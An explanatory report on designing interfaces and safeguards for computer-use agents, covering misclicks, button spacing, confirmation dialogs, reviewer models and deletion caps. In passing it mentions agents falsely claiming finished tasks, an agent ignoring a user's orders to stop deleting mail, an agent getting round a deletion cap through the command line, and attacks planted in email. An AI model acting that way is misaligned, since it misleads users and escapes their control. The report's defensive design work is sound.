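Practice can make some slips less common. Li and colleagues summarise a 2006 study by Byrne and Davis, in which people forgot to switch off the Tracker less often as they gained experience. In Li and colleagues' second experiment, participants had to clean the doughnut machine after only a third of the batches, so they practised this step less. They forgot it about 27% of the time, compared with 16% in the first experiment. They also had to remember a notice from the start of the batch, so the lack of practice may not be the only reason they forgot more often.

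A capture slip happens when a person falls back into a routine they have already learned. Experts have more of these routines and use them with less attention, so they may make fewer errors overall, but with a larger share of them being capture slips.

Nobody seems to have shown a comparable effect in agents. An experimenter could look for one by testing the same model at several stages of training, on tasks where the usual action is wrong. If more training on ordinary interfaces led to more of these errors, the model would resemble a human expert in this respect. Comparing different models wouldn't be enough, because they differ in much more than the amount of practice.

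### Does an agent click where the button used to be?

None of the four taxonomies of agent failures compared earlier has a class for capture slips. A developer could test for them by moving a dialog's Save button from its usual place on the left to the right and recording where the agent clicks. A lower hit rate wouldn't be enough to show a capture slip, since the model may find the new layout harder to read.

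The experimenter would need to compare clicks on the old position with clicks on another position that is equally far from the new button but has never held Save. If 12 of 100 clicks landed on the old position and 3 on the other, the difference would suggest that the model had learned where to expect the button. They should also check what the agent wrote, to distinguish slips from misread labels.

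To test for intruding habits, researchers could give an agent the same finished email twice, asking it once to send the email and once to save it as a draft. If the agent sometimes sent the email when asked to save it, but never saved it when asked to send it, its errors would favour sending, the more common action. Its written reasoning might then show whether it had lost track of the request or misunderstood it.

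Choi and colleagues came close to such a test when they gave an agent full screenshots from earlier runs, which could have led it to click where a control used to be. The agent missed more of its intended targets, and the share of tasks in which it failed to find a hidden command rose from 67.1% to 78.8%. The four failure labels don't record whether the misplaced clicks matched positions in the old screenshots, so it's unclear whether irrelevant detail distracted the agent or it copied a habit from an earlier run.

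### Remedies for forgotten steps

The most effective remedy for post-completion errors in people was to redesign the task so that no step remained after the goal was met. Byrne and Davis tried praising participants, reporting poor performance and retraining them, but none of these worked better than practice alone. When they changed the game so that players had to switch off the Tracker before the task was complete, the error disappeared. Cash machines that return the card before the money use the same design.

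Automatic saving does this for documents, and it works for both agents and people because neither has to remember to save. But a user who asks an agent to try out a change may not want the original file overwritten. In that case, the surrounding program could check for unsaved changes when the agent tries to stop, and report them before letting it stop.

Such a message would also be a reminder at the moment the action is needed. In a 2008 study that Li and colleagues describe, Chung and Byrne showed some players a cue just before they had to switch off the Tracker, and others a fixed cue earlier in the task. The late cue eliminated the error, but the early one had no reliable effect. An instruction to save its work in an agent's opening prompt resembles the early cue, but the program can resend that instruction at every step, so agents may not ignore it as people do. An experimenter could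 compare it with a message that appears only when the agent is about to stop.

Keeping the state visible helps with steps whose completion shows on the screen. Li and colleagues designed their doughnut machine to clear each compartment after use, so that participants couldn't see how far they had got. A word processor that marks unsaved documents in the title bar gives people and agents a cue that doesn't depend on memory. An agent can use this cue only if the mark is in the current screenshot and the model recognises what it means.

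Checklists are useful when the screen doesn't show which steps remain. Choi and colleagues' AGMem divides the instruction into subtasks before the agent acts, keeps the list in the agent's input, and has the agent state its current subtask before each action. AGMem raised success on OSWorld by a third compared with giving the agent full screenshots of earlier runs. But it also replaced those screenshots with small images of the relevant controls, so we can't tell how much the checklist contributed.

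A list made from the instruction alone may leave out saving the file if the user didn't mention it. An agent could also tick off a step it hasn't performed, much as agents claim to have finished tasks they have failed. It would be safer for the program to tick off "save the file" only after checking that the file on disk has changed.

The program can protect standing instructions by sending them to the model word for word at every step instead of summarizing them. If Yue's diagnosis was right, the model would then still have had her instruction, although it could have disregarded it. A mail program that holds every deletion until the user approves it would guard against unwanted deletions even if the model lost the instruction, provided the user doesn't approve requests out of habit.

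To guard against an intruding habit, a reminder should appear where the intended steps diverge from the familiar ones. For the draft email, the program could repeat "save as a draft, do not send" when the message is complete and the Send button is in view. If tests showed that a model clicked where a button used to be, its developer could also train it on screens with the controls in varied positions, so that position became a less reliable guide than the label.

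## Size and spacing of destructive buttons

Any software designer can move or enlarge a button without waiting for an agent's developer to retrain the agent on varied layouts. The usual advice when designing for human users is to make controls large and to keep destructive ones away from those used often. People's clicks scatter around their target, so more of them land on a larger button, and if there is a gap beside it, most of the misses land there instead of on a neighbouring button.

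*The Opposite of Fitts' Law*, a post on the programmer's blog Coding Horror, describes misclicks between closely spaced buttons. When the post appeared, about three pixels separated Gmail's Archive and Report Spam buttons, and the author hit Report Spam by accident every few days. He compares such layouts to a cockpit with the ejector seat button next to the cabin light button.

### Published minimum sizes

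The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets a minimum target size of 24 by 24 CSS pixels in version 2.2 of its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). A CSS pixel stays roughly the same apparent size on displays of different densities. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.8*, the minimum is meant to help people, especially those with hand tremors or other difficulties with fine movement, press a control without accidentally pressing the one beside it.

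A smaller target can still pass if it has enough space around it. A circle 24 pixels in diameter, centred on the target, must not overlap another target or the circle of another undersized target. Under this rule, 20-pixel buttons pass with 4 pixels between them but fail if they touch. Buttons of 24 pixels pass even if they touch. Other exceptions include links within a sentence and pins on a map, which have to be where the places are.

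W3C's minimum target size is the same for Delete as for any other button. Microsoft's *Guidelines for targeting* recommends touch targets 7.5 millimetres square (40 by 40 pixels on a display with 135 pixels per inch). It recommends more padding, and more distance from the edge of the content area, for targets that have severe consequences if touched by mistake, especially if people use them often.

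An agent has no tremor or fingertip, so these sizes have no special meaning for it. The reasoning behind them still applies if its clicks also scatter around the intended button.

### Archive beside Delete

Suppose an agent means to press Archive, a 24-pixel square with a Delete button of the same size to its right. The agent's clicks scatter around the centre of Archive in a bell curve with σ = 6 pixels in each direction, as in the earlier formula for hitting a button. The inputs in this example are illustrative.

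The right edge of Archive is 12 pixels from its centre. If g is the gap between the buttons, a click lands on Delete when it strays between 12 + g and 36 + g pixels to the right and less than 12 pixels up or down. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, we get

P(Delete) = [Φ((36 + g)/σ) − Φ((12 + g)/σ)] × erf(12/(√2σ))

With no gap, the first factor is 2.28% and the second is 95.4%, so the agent hits Delete about 2.2% of the time. A 12-pixel gap puts the near edge of Delete four standard deviations away, which lowers the chance to about 0.003%.

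The agent may also pick the wrong element and click it accurately. Suppose it does this in 2% of its attempts, and a quarter of those clicks are on Delete. That adds 0.5 percentage points to the rate of mistaken clicks on Delete, whatever the gap between the buttons.

| Gap between Archive and Delete | Scatter only | Scatter and wrong elements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 4 px | 0.4% | 0.9% |
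| 8 px | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| 12 px | 0.003% | 0.5% |

An agent that archived 1,000 messages would accidentally delete about 26 of them with no gap between the buttons and about 5 with a 12-pixel gap. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the first 8 pixels. The gap prevents near misses but not wrong-element clicks, so widening it further would not prevent the remaining five or so deletions.

Real agents may benefit less from a gap than the agent in the example. Without a gap, scatter causes most of that agent's deletions. In the *ConClick* data, the largest class of misses was clicks on another element well away from the target, and a gap of a few pixels would not prevent those.

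The same calculation shows that two layouts can both pass W3C's test even though one protects the user better. With 24-pixel buttons that touch, scatter alone makes an agent aiming for Archive click Delete 2.2% of the time. With 20-pixel buttons 4 pixels apart, that falls to 0.9%. But the smaller Archive button is harder to hit, so the agent succeeds 82% of the time instead of 91%. Most of the extra misses land on blank space, so a designer might accept them next to Delete but not in a row of harmless buttons.

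A gap also has to be wide compared with σ measured on the real screen. If a program shrinks the screenshot to a third of its width, a σ of 6 pixels in the image becomes 18 on the screen. With the 12-pixel gap, the chance of hitting Delete is then 4.3%, which is higher than with the sharper image and no gap. A designer who tests a layout only with people, or with one agent, could easily miss this.

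### Larger buttons and visible labels in UI-Verse

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, tested how changing the interface affects agents when the model stays the same. For their test suite, UI-Verse, they built several versions of a word processor, MiniWord, all with the same 63 functions. The baseline versions follow ten usability rules by the interface researcher Jakob Nielsen. The revised versions add one or more of four rules meant for agents.

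One added rule is that an agent should be able to perceive every important state in the current screenshot. One example revision under this rule makes the buttons larger. Another always shows each button's name, which the baseline shows only when the pointer hovers over the button.

The researchers wrote tasks that depended on the parts of the interface they had changed, and gave each agent up to 30 steps. Qwen3-VL is a general vision-language model, OpenCUA is trained specifically for computer use, and Agent-S3 combines a planner with a separate grounding model.

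| Agent | Success, baseline | Success, revised | Average time, baseline | Average time, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.13 | 0.31 | 102 s | 88 s |
| OpenCUA | 0.12 | 0.32 | 229 s | 157 s |
| Agent-S3 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 268 s | 193 s |

Liu and colleagues report that with all four rules together, Qwen3-VL's score improved from 0.13 to 0.59 and Agent-S3's from 0.21 to 0.61, without retraining either agent.

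A language model then attributed each failed run to perception, grounding or reasoning. For Agent-S3, under the rule about visible states, grounding failures fell from 42% to 12% of all runs and perception failures from 7% to 3%, while reasoning failures rose from 25% to 37%. Human annotators' figures differed somewhat but showed the same shifts, with grounding failures falling from 33% to 11% and reasoning failures rising from 26% to 33%.

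Reasoning failures probably rose because an agent that hits more of its targets also reaches more steps where its plan can fail, not because bigger buttons made it reason worse.

Larger buttons may explain the drop in grounding failures, but visible labels could have the same effect, and the published result combines all the changes made under that rule. The tasks also depended on the redesigned controls, so an agent doing ordinary work would probably gain less.

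The experiment's more serious limitation for destructive buttons is that it measured task completion, not accidental presses. It also did not vary spacing alone. If the toolbar stayed the same length, enlarging the Archive button could even move its edge closer to Delete. To measure accidental deletion, an experimenter would keep the buttons the same size, vary the gap between them, and count how often an agent pressed Delete after writing that it would press Archive.

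The revisions did not seem to bother people. Four volunteer researchers with backgrounds in computer science and AI compared six screenshots from each version and rated appearance, fluency of interaction, layout and overall usability. Most of their judgments were ties, with a slight preference for the revised version in some comparisons, mainly under the rule about visible states. Because the volunteers did not use the program itself, their ratings don't show whether people would press fewer wrong buttons.

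### Labels, colour and position

To prevent the mistaken deletions that still happen when buttons are spaced apart, the designer has to help the agent recognise the right button. A text label is the most promising aid, because the small model in *Seg2Click* hit text targets much more often than icons.

Labels that appear only on hover are much less useful to an agent than to a person. Someone unsure about a bin-shaped icon can rest the pointer on it, read "Delete" and move away. An agent usually moves and clicks in a single action, so it doesn't see the label before clicking. It could hover first and take another screenshot, but only if it suspected that it needed to.

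Button labels should also differ clearly in meaning. "Archive" and "Delete" are easy to tell apart, but a toolbar with both "Remove" and "Delete" can lead to a wrong choice, and a wide gap between the two wouldn't make it clear which one keeps the file.

Colour is harder to assess because UI-Verse did not test it on its own. A person can notice a red Delete button while their hand is still moving, in time to stop. An agent can use the colour only when it reads the screenshot, before it chooses where to click. If the model has learned that designers use red for dangerous actions, the colour may help it tell two similar icons apart. But red also marks unread messages, sale prices and many harmless buttons.

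One way position can help is through consistency, such as keeping Archive in the same place on every page. A second UI-Verse rule calls for stable layouts and consistent controls. After revisions to follow this rule, Qwen3-VL's success rate rose from 0.26 to 0.38. Agent-S3's rose from 0.18 to 0.45, but its results varied so much between runs that the size of the gain is uncertain. The revisions also included changes unrelated to position, such as replacing a dragging gesture with explicit controls for rotating and moving an image.

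The other way is to move Delete from the toolbar into a menu. A single stray click can then open the menu but can't delete anything, and the open menu will be visible in the next screenshot. But an agent with a legitimate reason to delete something may not find the command. Choi and colleagues needed a separate class for failures in which the necessary command was out of sight.

### Agents that choose from a numbered list

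Spacing matters little for an agent that picks from a numbered list of controls, because the surrounding program activates the chosen element directly or clicks its centre. In the Archive example, the scatter is then zero, which leaves only the 0.5% that comes from choosing the wrong element. Archive and Delete can be adjacent in the list even if their buttons are at opposite ends of the screen.

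The names in the list matter much more. If both buttons are icons that the developer didn't name, each may appear in the list only as "button". A model that also receives the screenshot can try to match the numbers to the pictures, but it still has to recognise the icons.

A list can also be incomplete. *TargetFinder* (Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which the Windows accessibility interface on its own revealed 74% of the targets on the screen. If Archive is missing from the list, the model has to pick something else, click by coordinates or give up.

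Some systems build the list from the screenshot instead. OmniParser detects controls in the image and passes them to a language model, so it doesn't depend on developers' descriptions. Spacing could matter again, because the detector has to separate one control from the next. REMAUI, an older program that Ben Akouche and colleagues used for comparison, merges components that are close together. If a detector drew one box around Archive and Delete, the centre of that box would be on the border between them.

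### Cursors that snap to the nearest control

Instead of changing the buttons, a developer can change how the pointer selects them. The best-known aid of this kind is the bubble cursor, which Grossman and Balakrishnan (2005), in *The Bubble Cursor*, designed for people. It is a circle that constantly changes size so that it always captures exactly one target:

1. Find the two targets whose edges are nearest to the pointer.
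2. Measure how large the circle would have to be to contain the nearest one completely.
3. Measure how large it could be before touching the second.
4. Use the smaller of the two sizes. If the circle doesn't cover the whole of the nearest target, extend it around that target.

The bubble cursor divides the entire screen, blank space included, so that every point belongs to the nearest control. In one experiment, 12 people missed on their first click 2.98% of the time with an ordinary pointer and 1.58% with the bubble cursor. They were also faster with the bubble cursor, taking 0.93 seconds per target instead of 1.08.

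The bubble cursor makes use of the blank space around targets, so it can't do much for buttons that touch. Mott and Wobbrock note in *Beating the bubble* that it works like an ordinary pointer on small, dense targets. Their alternative magnifies crowded targets, much as some agents zoom in on part of a screenshot.

Snapping also requires the program to locate the controls. Dixon, Fogarty and Wobbrock (2012), in *A General-Purpose Target-Aware Pointing Enhancement Using Pixel-Level Analysis of Graphical Interfaces*, built a bubble cursor for the whole Windows 7 desktop. They created 754 patterns for recognising controls and 714 annotations about how the cursor should treat them. Ben Akouche and colleagues trained a detector on 520 screenshots with about 38,000 labelled controls, and used it to run a bubble cursor on Windows and Ubuntu. The detector takes less than 210 milliseconds on an ordinary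 laptop.

Both systems are for people, but the program that runs an agent could do the same with the coordinates a model gives it. The Archive example shows the gains and losses if we again assume that the two buttons are 12 pixels apart, with no other controls nearby, and ignore wrong-element clicks.

| Rule for the click | Presses Archive | Presses nothing | Presses Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No snapping | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.003% |
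| Snap to the nearest control | 99.87% | 0% | 0.13% |
| Snap, but never to Delete | 99.997% | 0% | 0.003% |

With ordinary snapping, the boundary between the buttons is in the middle of the gap, 18 pixels (three standard deviations) from the centre of Archive. Any click to the right of that line presses Delete. The agent succeeds more often with snapping, but it also deletes a message about 45 times as often as it would without it. That may be a good trade when both buttons open folders, but a deleted message may be gone, whereas a click on blank space would usually have done nothing and the agent could have tried again.

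Snapping can do more harm when a click lands far from its target, because the nearest control is then probably the wrong one. Few places on a typical screen are far from every control; the screenshots that Ben Akouche and colleagues labelled contain 73 on average. Snapping also cannot correct a click that lands on another element, because that element is already the nearest. Most of the misses in *ConClick* were of this kind.

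People close a context menu by clicking on an empty part of the screen. Dixon and colleagues found that the bubble cursor conflicts with this. The cursor always selects the nearest control, so no click lands on empty space. An agent using this cursor that tried to close a menu it had opened by mistake could press one of the menu's commands instead.

Selecting an empty spot with a bubble cursor requires a mode switch. *DynaSpot* (2009), a later technique for people, addresses this by making the cursor's reach depend on how fast the pointer is moving. An agent's pointer has no meaningful speed, but a developer could let the model choose between two actions, one that snaps to a control and presses it, and one that clicks an exact position without snapping.

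The last row of the table uses an idea from Dixon and colleagues, who noticed that small, minor icons under a search box caught clicks meant for the box. They suggested marking such icons so that the cursor would select them only when directly over them. If Delete were marked this way, a click in the gap would go to Archive, and only a click directly on Delete would delete anything. Microsoft's 2013 *Guidelines for targeting*, written for Windows 8, contain a similar restriction. When someone slides a finger across a row of small targets, the system may connect the touch to a nearby target if its action is non-destructive, such as changing the date on a calendar.

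To use this rule, the program has to identify which controls are destructive. It could look for words such as "Delete" or "Remove", but it would miss an unlabelled icon, or a button called "Clean up" that empties a folder. A cautious developer could instead allow snapping only to controls known to be harmless.

The program could also compare the name of the control under the click with the target the agent stated. If the agent wrote "Archive" but its coordinates fall on Delete, the program can refuse the click and send back a new screenshot. This would stop a misclick on Delete whatever the intended target, provided the program can identify the control. But if the agent has wrongly decided to click Delete, the names will match and the program will allow the click.

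## Confirmation dialogs

Many programs show a confirmation dialog before deleting something, because a wider gap between buttons won't stop an agent that has wrongly decided to delete it. The dialog interrupts the task, states the consequence ("Delete 14 messages permanently?") and requires a second action. It is a forcing function, a design that blocks an action until some condition is met, but a weak one because the condition is only another click.

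That click protects the user only if a fresh judgment lies behind it. Let e be the chance that the first decision to delete was wrong, and m the chance that whoever answers the dialog misses the error. Then

P(wrong deletion) = e × m

Suppose e is 5%. If the second judgment misses one error in ten, wrong deletions fall to 0.5%. If it mostly repeats the reasoning behind the first and misses nine in ten, they fall only to 4.5%. The benefit depends on how the second judgment performs on the errors, not on all dialogs. Someone who always clicks "Yes" gives the right answer 95% of the time in this example but prevents no wrong deletions.

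### Why people click "Yes"

Suppose someone means to delete an old draft but has selected the final version. A dialog that reads "Delete this file?" won't alert them, because they do want to delete a file. They confirm their intention, which was right, and miss that they selected the wrong file. Norman's van driver, who kept saying "window" for "mirror", had the same problem of checking at the wrong level of description. A dialog that names the file lets the person compare it with the one they meant to delete, if they read the name.

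People read warnings less carefully as they see more of them, an effect psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, measured it in 102 students who installed apps on their own phones over three working weeks. Whenever a student chose an app, the researchers' app store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The students saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday. The researchers had told them to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and the students had passed a quiz on those four.

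Of the 7,248 warnings, 2,695 included a forbidden permission. The students obeyed these warnings substantially less often as the weeks went by, but the decline was much slower for the 47 students whose warnings kept changing in appearance. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the benefit of such changes at 20 percent.

The students knew which permissions to refuse, so the decline wasn't due to ignorance. Delete dialogs may well produce a stronger habit than these warnings did, because students should have refused more than a third of the warnings' requests, whereas people who open a delete dialog nearly always want to delete something.

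### The Citigroup order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading firm meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. At more than $7,600 a unit, this created a basket worth $444 billion.

This account comes from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, which fined the firm £27.8 million. A second regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined it a further £33.9 million in its own *Final Notice* (2024). In this report's terms, the error looks like a description slip, because the right number went into the wrong one of two similar fields.

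The trader did check the size of the order, in a field that multiplied the number of units by the price of the index. But a data feed had failed, and the system had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed the trader's own input with a minus sign, −58,000,000, which was close enough to the expected figure to look like confirmation. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader looked only at this one.

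A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some reported "hard blocks", limits that a trader cannot override. Most were "soft" warnings, and the trader dismissed all of these with one click, without scrolling down. One soft warning was about the total value of the basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found.

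The trader clicked "OK" on a last dialog, headed "Final Trade Confirmation". It showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

| Check | What happened | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on each order | Cancelled 58 orders | $248bn |
| Soft warnings | Trader overrode them | None |
| Final confirmation | Trader clicked "OK" | None |
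| Checks on entry to the trading system | Rejected 7 orders | $7bn |
| Automatic controls during trading | Suspended 242 orders | $163bn |

Only the checks that did not depend on the trader's answer stopped any orders. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million before the trader cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. The trader had noticed the error in a separate risk system, which showed a large and growing negative position instead of a positive one.

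The FCA criticised the design of the pop-up, but it identified the lack of a hard limit on the basket's total value as the main failure. The firm's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013. Eleven days after the incident, the firm introduced a $4 billion limit in London. That would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. If a trader enters $580 million instead of $58 million, the order falls below the limit and the firm still depends on someone reading a warning.

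An agent wouldn't get bored by 711 warnings, but one working from a screenshot would also see only 18 of them unless it scrolled, and it too might accept −58,000,000 as a match for the number in its instructions.

### When the agent answers the dialog

A developer can let the agent, another model or the user decide whether to confirm an action. If the agent answers the application's own dialog, the same model chooses the action and decides whether to confirm it. It has the same goal and almost the same history both times, and the main new evidence is the dialog.

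A confirmation dialog may be enough to catch a slip. If the agent wrote "click Archive" and the next screenshot shows "Delete this message?", the dialog conflicts with what the agent intended. When the agent makes a mistake, the dialog matches its intention. An agent that wrongly believes a folder contains only duplicates expects to see "Delete this folder?" and has no reason to cancel.

Suppose 10 slips and 10 mistakes open a delete dialog, and the agent cancels nine of the slips but only one of the mistakes. One slip and nine mistakes get through, so the agent still deletes the wrong thing 10 times. The benefit depends heavily on the mix of errors:

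| Errors that open the dialog | Slips that get through | Mistakes that get through | Wrong deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 slips, 5 mistakes | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10 slips, 10 mistakes | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 slips, 15 mistakes | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14 |

A confirmation dialog might catch some lapses but not others. If a summary of the history left out "don't delete anything until I tell you to", the instruction will still be missing when the dialog appears. If the instruction is still in the model's input but had no effect on the first decision, the dialog might work as a late reminder, like the cue that helped players remember to switch off the Tracker.

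The cancellation rates in the example are invented. To measure the rate for slips, an experimenter could wait until an agent tries to click Archive, secretly redirect the click to Delete, and record whether the agent cancels when the dialog appears. For mistakes, the experimenter could leave a misleading note in the files, such as one that describes a folder of originals as duplicates. The experiment would also need tasks in which deletion is correct, because an agent that cancelled every dialog would otherwise get a perfect score.

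The dialog's wording matters here too. If an agent has picked the wrong row in a list of customers, "Delete this customer?" gives no sign of the error, while "Delete Dana Reyes and 14 invoices?" gives the agent a name and a quantity to compare with its instructions.

Agents can also confirm by accident. If the model sends several actions at once, such as a click followed by the Enter key, Enter may activate the dialog's default button before the model has seen the dialog. Making Cancel the default would protect against this. The buttons also need space between them, because an agent aiming for Cancel can hit Delete.

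Repetition doesn't habituate an agent, but training could have a similar effect if the agent had to confirm almost every dialog to complete its training tasks. Developers could counter this by including tasks in which the agent should cancel.

### The cost of an extra step

*A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) tested seven established principles of interface design on agents in controlled comparisons, using three models, each with two ways of observing the page. Adding a confirmation increased the effort of interaction in the tasks tested. Gao notes that the results don't measure the safety value of confirmation.

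That caveat matters because in a task where the agent makes no error, a confirmation can only add steps. Gao's design system, Affora, still includes the rule "Reversal over confirmation", with its evidence marked as partly measured and partly proposed. The measurements that bear on this rule cover only the burden of confirmation, so they can't show that reversal prevents more harm. The models were also small or mid-sized, and a stronger one might handle the extra step more efficiently.

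A rough calculation shows when the step is worth taking. Let C be the cost of one confirmation and L the loss from one wrong deletion. The confirmation pays for itself if

e × (1 − m) × L > C

Here C is 6.5 seconds, about the average delay Xu measured between an agent's observation and its action. If a wrong deletion takes an hour to repair and the agent catches half its errors at the dialog, the confirmation is worthwhile once more than about 0.36% of deletions, or one in 277, are wrong. This treats the agent's time as equal to the user's, which probably overstates the burden of confirming. If the agent never cancels, m is 1 and the confirmation wastes time at any error rate.

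Some agents also have trouble operating dialogs at all. In another of Gao's studies, an agent attempted the same tasks on components built with plain HTML and with eight popular design libraries. It succeeded in 19 of 27 attempts at the dialog tasks, passing all three with plain HTML and failing all three with one library. Three attempts per version are too few to rank the libraries, but the results suggest that a dialog people find easy can still keep an agent from doing work it should do.

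### Dialogs that never reach the agent

An agent might click a risky button assuming it can still cancel afterwards. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why this is unsafe with two examples from the file-sharing app Dropbox. Tapping "Delete link" opens a confirmation dialog and leaves the link in place, but tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the file at once.

Neither a person nor an agent can tell from the label which of these will happen. People can learn how the apps they use every day behave, but an agent may be meeting an app for the first time, and an update can change the sequence. The two Dropbox screens are only an illustration and don't show how common such inconsistencies are, but they give developers a reason to have the agent check the object before the first click and treat any later dialog as an extra safeguard.

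MobileGrail is a small model that reviews an agent's actions on a phone, and its training takes account of this uncertainty. The researchers label a tap that only opens a dialog as safe. But if nothing on the screen shows whether an unauthorised tap will take effect immediately, they don't penalise the reviewer for calling it unsafe. A reviewer trained to wait for a dialog could object too late in an app that doesn't have one.

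In a browser, some confirmations are part of the web page, while others are native dialogs, which the browser draws outside the page. An agent that works only from images of the page may never see a native dialog. The program that controls the browser then has to answer the dialog, and how the program answers depends on its configuration.

If the program accepts native dialogs automatically, the safeguard disappears without the agent or the user knowing it existed. If it cancels them, nothing gets deleted, but the agent may not understand why and may keep clicking Delete. It would be safer for the program to pause, send the dialog's text to the model or the user, and wait for an answer. An agent that receives screenshots of the whole desktop has a better chance of seeing the dialog.

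### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model can examine an action before it happens, even if the application has no dialog. Its judgment is more independent if it doesn't start from the agent's explanation. MobileGrail receives the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps, but not the agent's reasoning. It also keeps a running record of what the user has authorised.

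In one example, the user authorises a transfer of $30 to Daniel, and the agent looks up Daniel's number in WhatsApp. Several steps later, it selects a recipient with a different number. The reviewer has the right number in its record, so it can object to the recipient even though the user did want to send $30. People skip this comparison when they confirm what they intend to do without checking what the action will affect.

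Zhang and colleagues tested MobileGrail on 210 runs containing violations, each paired with a harmless run. The 2-billion-parameter version blocked 76.2% of the violating actions and interrupted 15.7% of the harmless runs at least once. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the much larger model whose judgments they used to train MobileGrail, blocked 95.5% and interrupted 7.6%. The violations came from deliberate attacks, such as instructions planted in an email, so these rates may not apply to ordinary misclicks.

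The researchers also tested the reviewer on 35 pairs of steps in which the agent performed the same action, once with the user's permission and once without. One version of the reviewer blocked the unauthorised action and allowed the authorised one in 22 pairs, but in only seven when it had no record of what the user had authorised. A reviewer that just looks for dangerous buttons is unlikely to tell such pairs apart, because the action is the same in both.

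A reviewer can make the same errors as the agent even if it is a different model. The models in *ConClick* often picked the same wrong element, so a reviewer may also approve the agent's wrong choice. If the user's instruction is ambiguous, both may misread it in the same way. A developer should therefore measure how many of this agent's errors the reviewer catches, because the reviewer's average accuracy on other runs could be misleading.

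Reviews take time as well. On a phone, the fastest version of MobileGrail with 2 billion parameters had a median delay of 4.7 seconds, which would add almost four minutes to a 50-step task. But blocking an action needn't end the task. When MobileGrail guarded an agent on 110 tasks that included attacks, the agent received an explanation of each block and could continue with the user's request. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58.

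*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that uses a language model as a reviewer only to decide whether the user must approve an action. The prototype sorts actions by whether they can be reversed and sends doubtful cases, such as button clicks, to the model. A wrong decision either lets the click go ahead without the user's approval or interrupts the user unnecessarily, which wears out their patience.

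### Asking the user

The user knows what they wanted, so they can catch mistakes that the agent and a reviewing model share. They can also restore an instruction that the agent has lost. But their answer depends on what the approval request shows them.

Suppose an agent intends to click Archive but produces coordinates that fall on Delete. If the confirmation dialog repeats the agent's text, the user reads "Click Archive?" and approves. The user has approved the agent's intention, but the click deletes the message. To prevent this, the dialog should show the name of the control and the affected items as read from the interface itself. An image of the screen with the proposed click marked on it would also help.

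*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats permission as one of several design choices for high-impact actions. Designers also have to decide how to indicate the risk and distinguish levels of impact. If the request looks the same for adding a product to a shopping cart as for paying for it, users have to judge the difference in impact themselves.

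Mozannar and colleagues observed 12 people using Magentic-UI for an hour each. Six thought adding items to a cart was too low-risk to need approval. Two found the number of approvals about right, and another two preferred more than were strictly necessary. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan just after requesting the change themselves.

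These are opinions from a small group trying the system for the first time, and they don't show how often people approve a wrong action. An hour is also too short to show what happens after weeks of requests. If people respond to these requests as the students did to permission warnings, even those who start by reading every request will read fewer later.

Many participants also said they would want to run tasks in the background. That saves time, but a confirmation request may then arrive when they haven't seen the steps leading up to it. Some struggled to work out what had happened when they returned to a task. One noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but accepted the result anyway, saying "I'm just gonna trust it". This participant was accepting an answer rather than approving an action, but the example shows that a person can notice a problem and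 still do nothing about it.

Combining requests reduces interruptions but can hide an error. If an agent is about to delete 300 emails, 300 separate dialogs would encourage people to click without reading. A single dialog with 300 subject lines would have the same weakness as Citigroup's pop-up. The program could instead show the total, group the emails by sender and put unusual items, such as starred messages, first. It should also let the user remove items from the list. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted an option besides approving and refusing.

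### Typing the name, and limits nobody can click away

Some programs require more than a click to confirm an action, such as typing a project's name before deleting it. Someone who has selected "website-live" but thinks they are deleting "website-test" will find that the name they type doesn't match. The protection is weaker if the dialog displays the name, since the user can copy it without thinking about what it refers to.

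When an agent has to type "website-live" to confirm an action, the obvious solution is to copy the name from the dialog. Agents are good at copying, so a correct entry doesn't show that the agent has compared the name with the user's request. The log may even look more reassuring than it would after a click, because the agent appears to have identified the project deliberately.

A developer can recover some of the dialog's value by requiring the agent, before it opens the dialog, to state which project it means to delete and quote the part of the user's instruction that says so. The program would then compare the stated name with the one in the dialog and block the deletion if they differ. Like the check on the name of the control under a click, this stops slips but not mistakes, unless the program or a reviewer also checks the stated name against the original instruction.

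Other ways of slowing people down also lose their effect with agents. A button that stays inactive for five seconds gives a person time to reconsider, but an agent can wait and then click. The delay is useful only if the program makes the model look at the screen and decide again. Warnings that change their appearance may help a person who has stopped reading them out of boredom, but an agent doesn't get bored, and an unfamiliar layout could make the dialog harder for it to operate.

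A limit in the program that runs the agent works even when nobody is paying attention. The developer could cap an agent at 20 deletions per task and let the user raise the cap only through a setting the agent can't change. In a case like Yue's, this would have limited the loss to 20 messages even though the agent ignored her orders to stop. The cap has to cover every way of deleting messages, or an agent that reaches it in the mail program could continue from the command line.

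The right cap on deletions depends on the job. A cap of 20 would obstruct someone who wants to clear out 5,000 newsletters, but raising it to 5,000 would protect hardly anyone's inbox. A cap also ignores which messages the agent deletes, so even a cap of 20 would not stop it from deleting a signed contract.

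## Undo, and noticing that something went wrong

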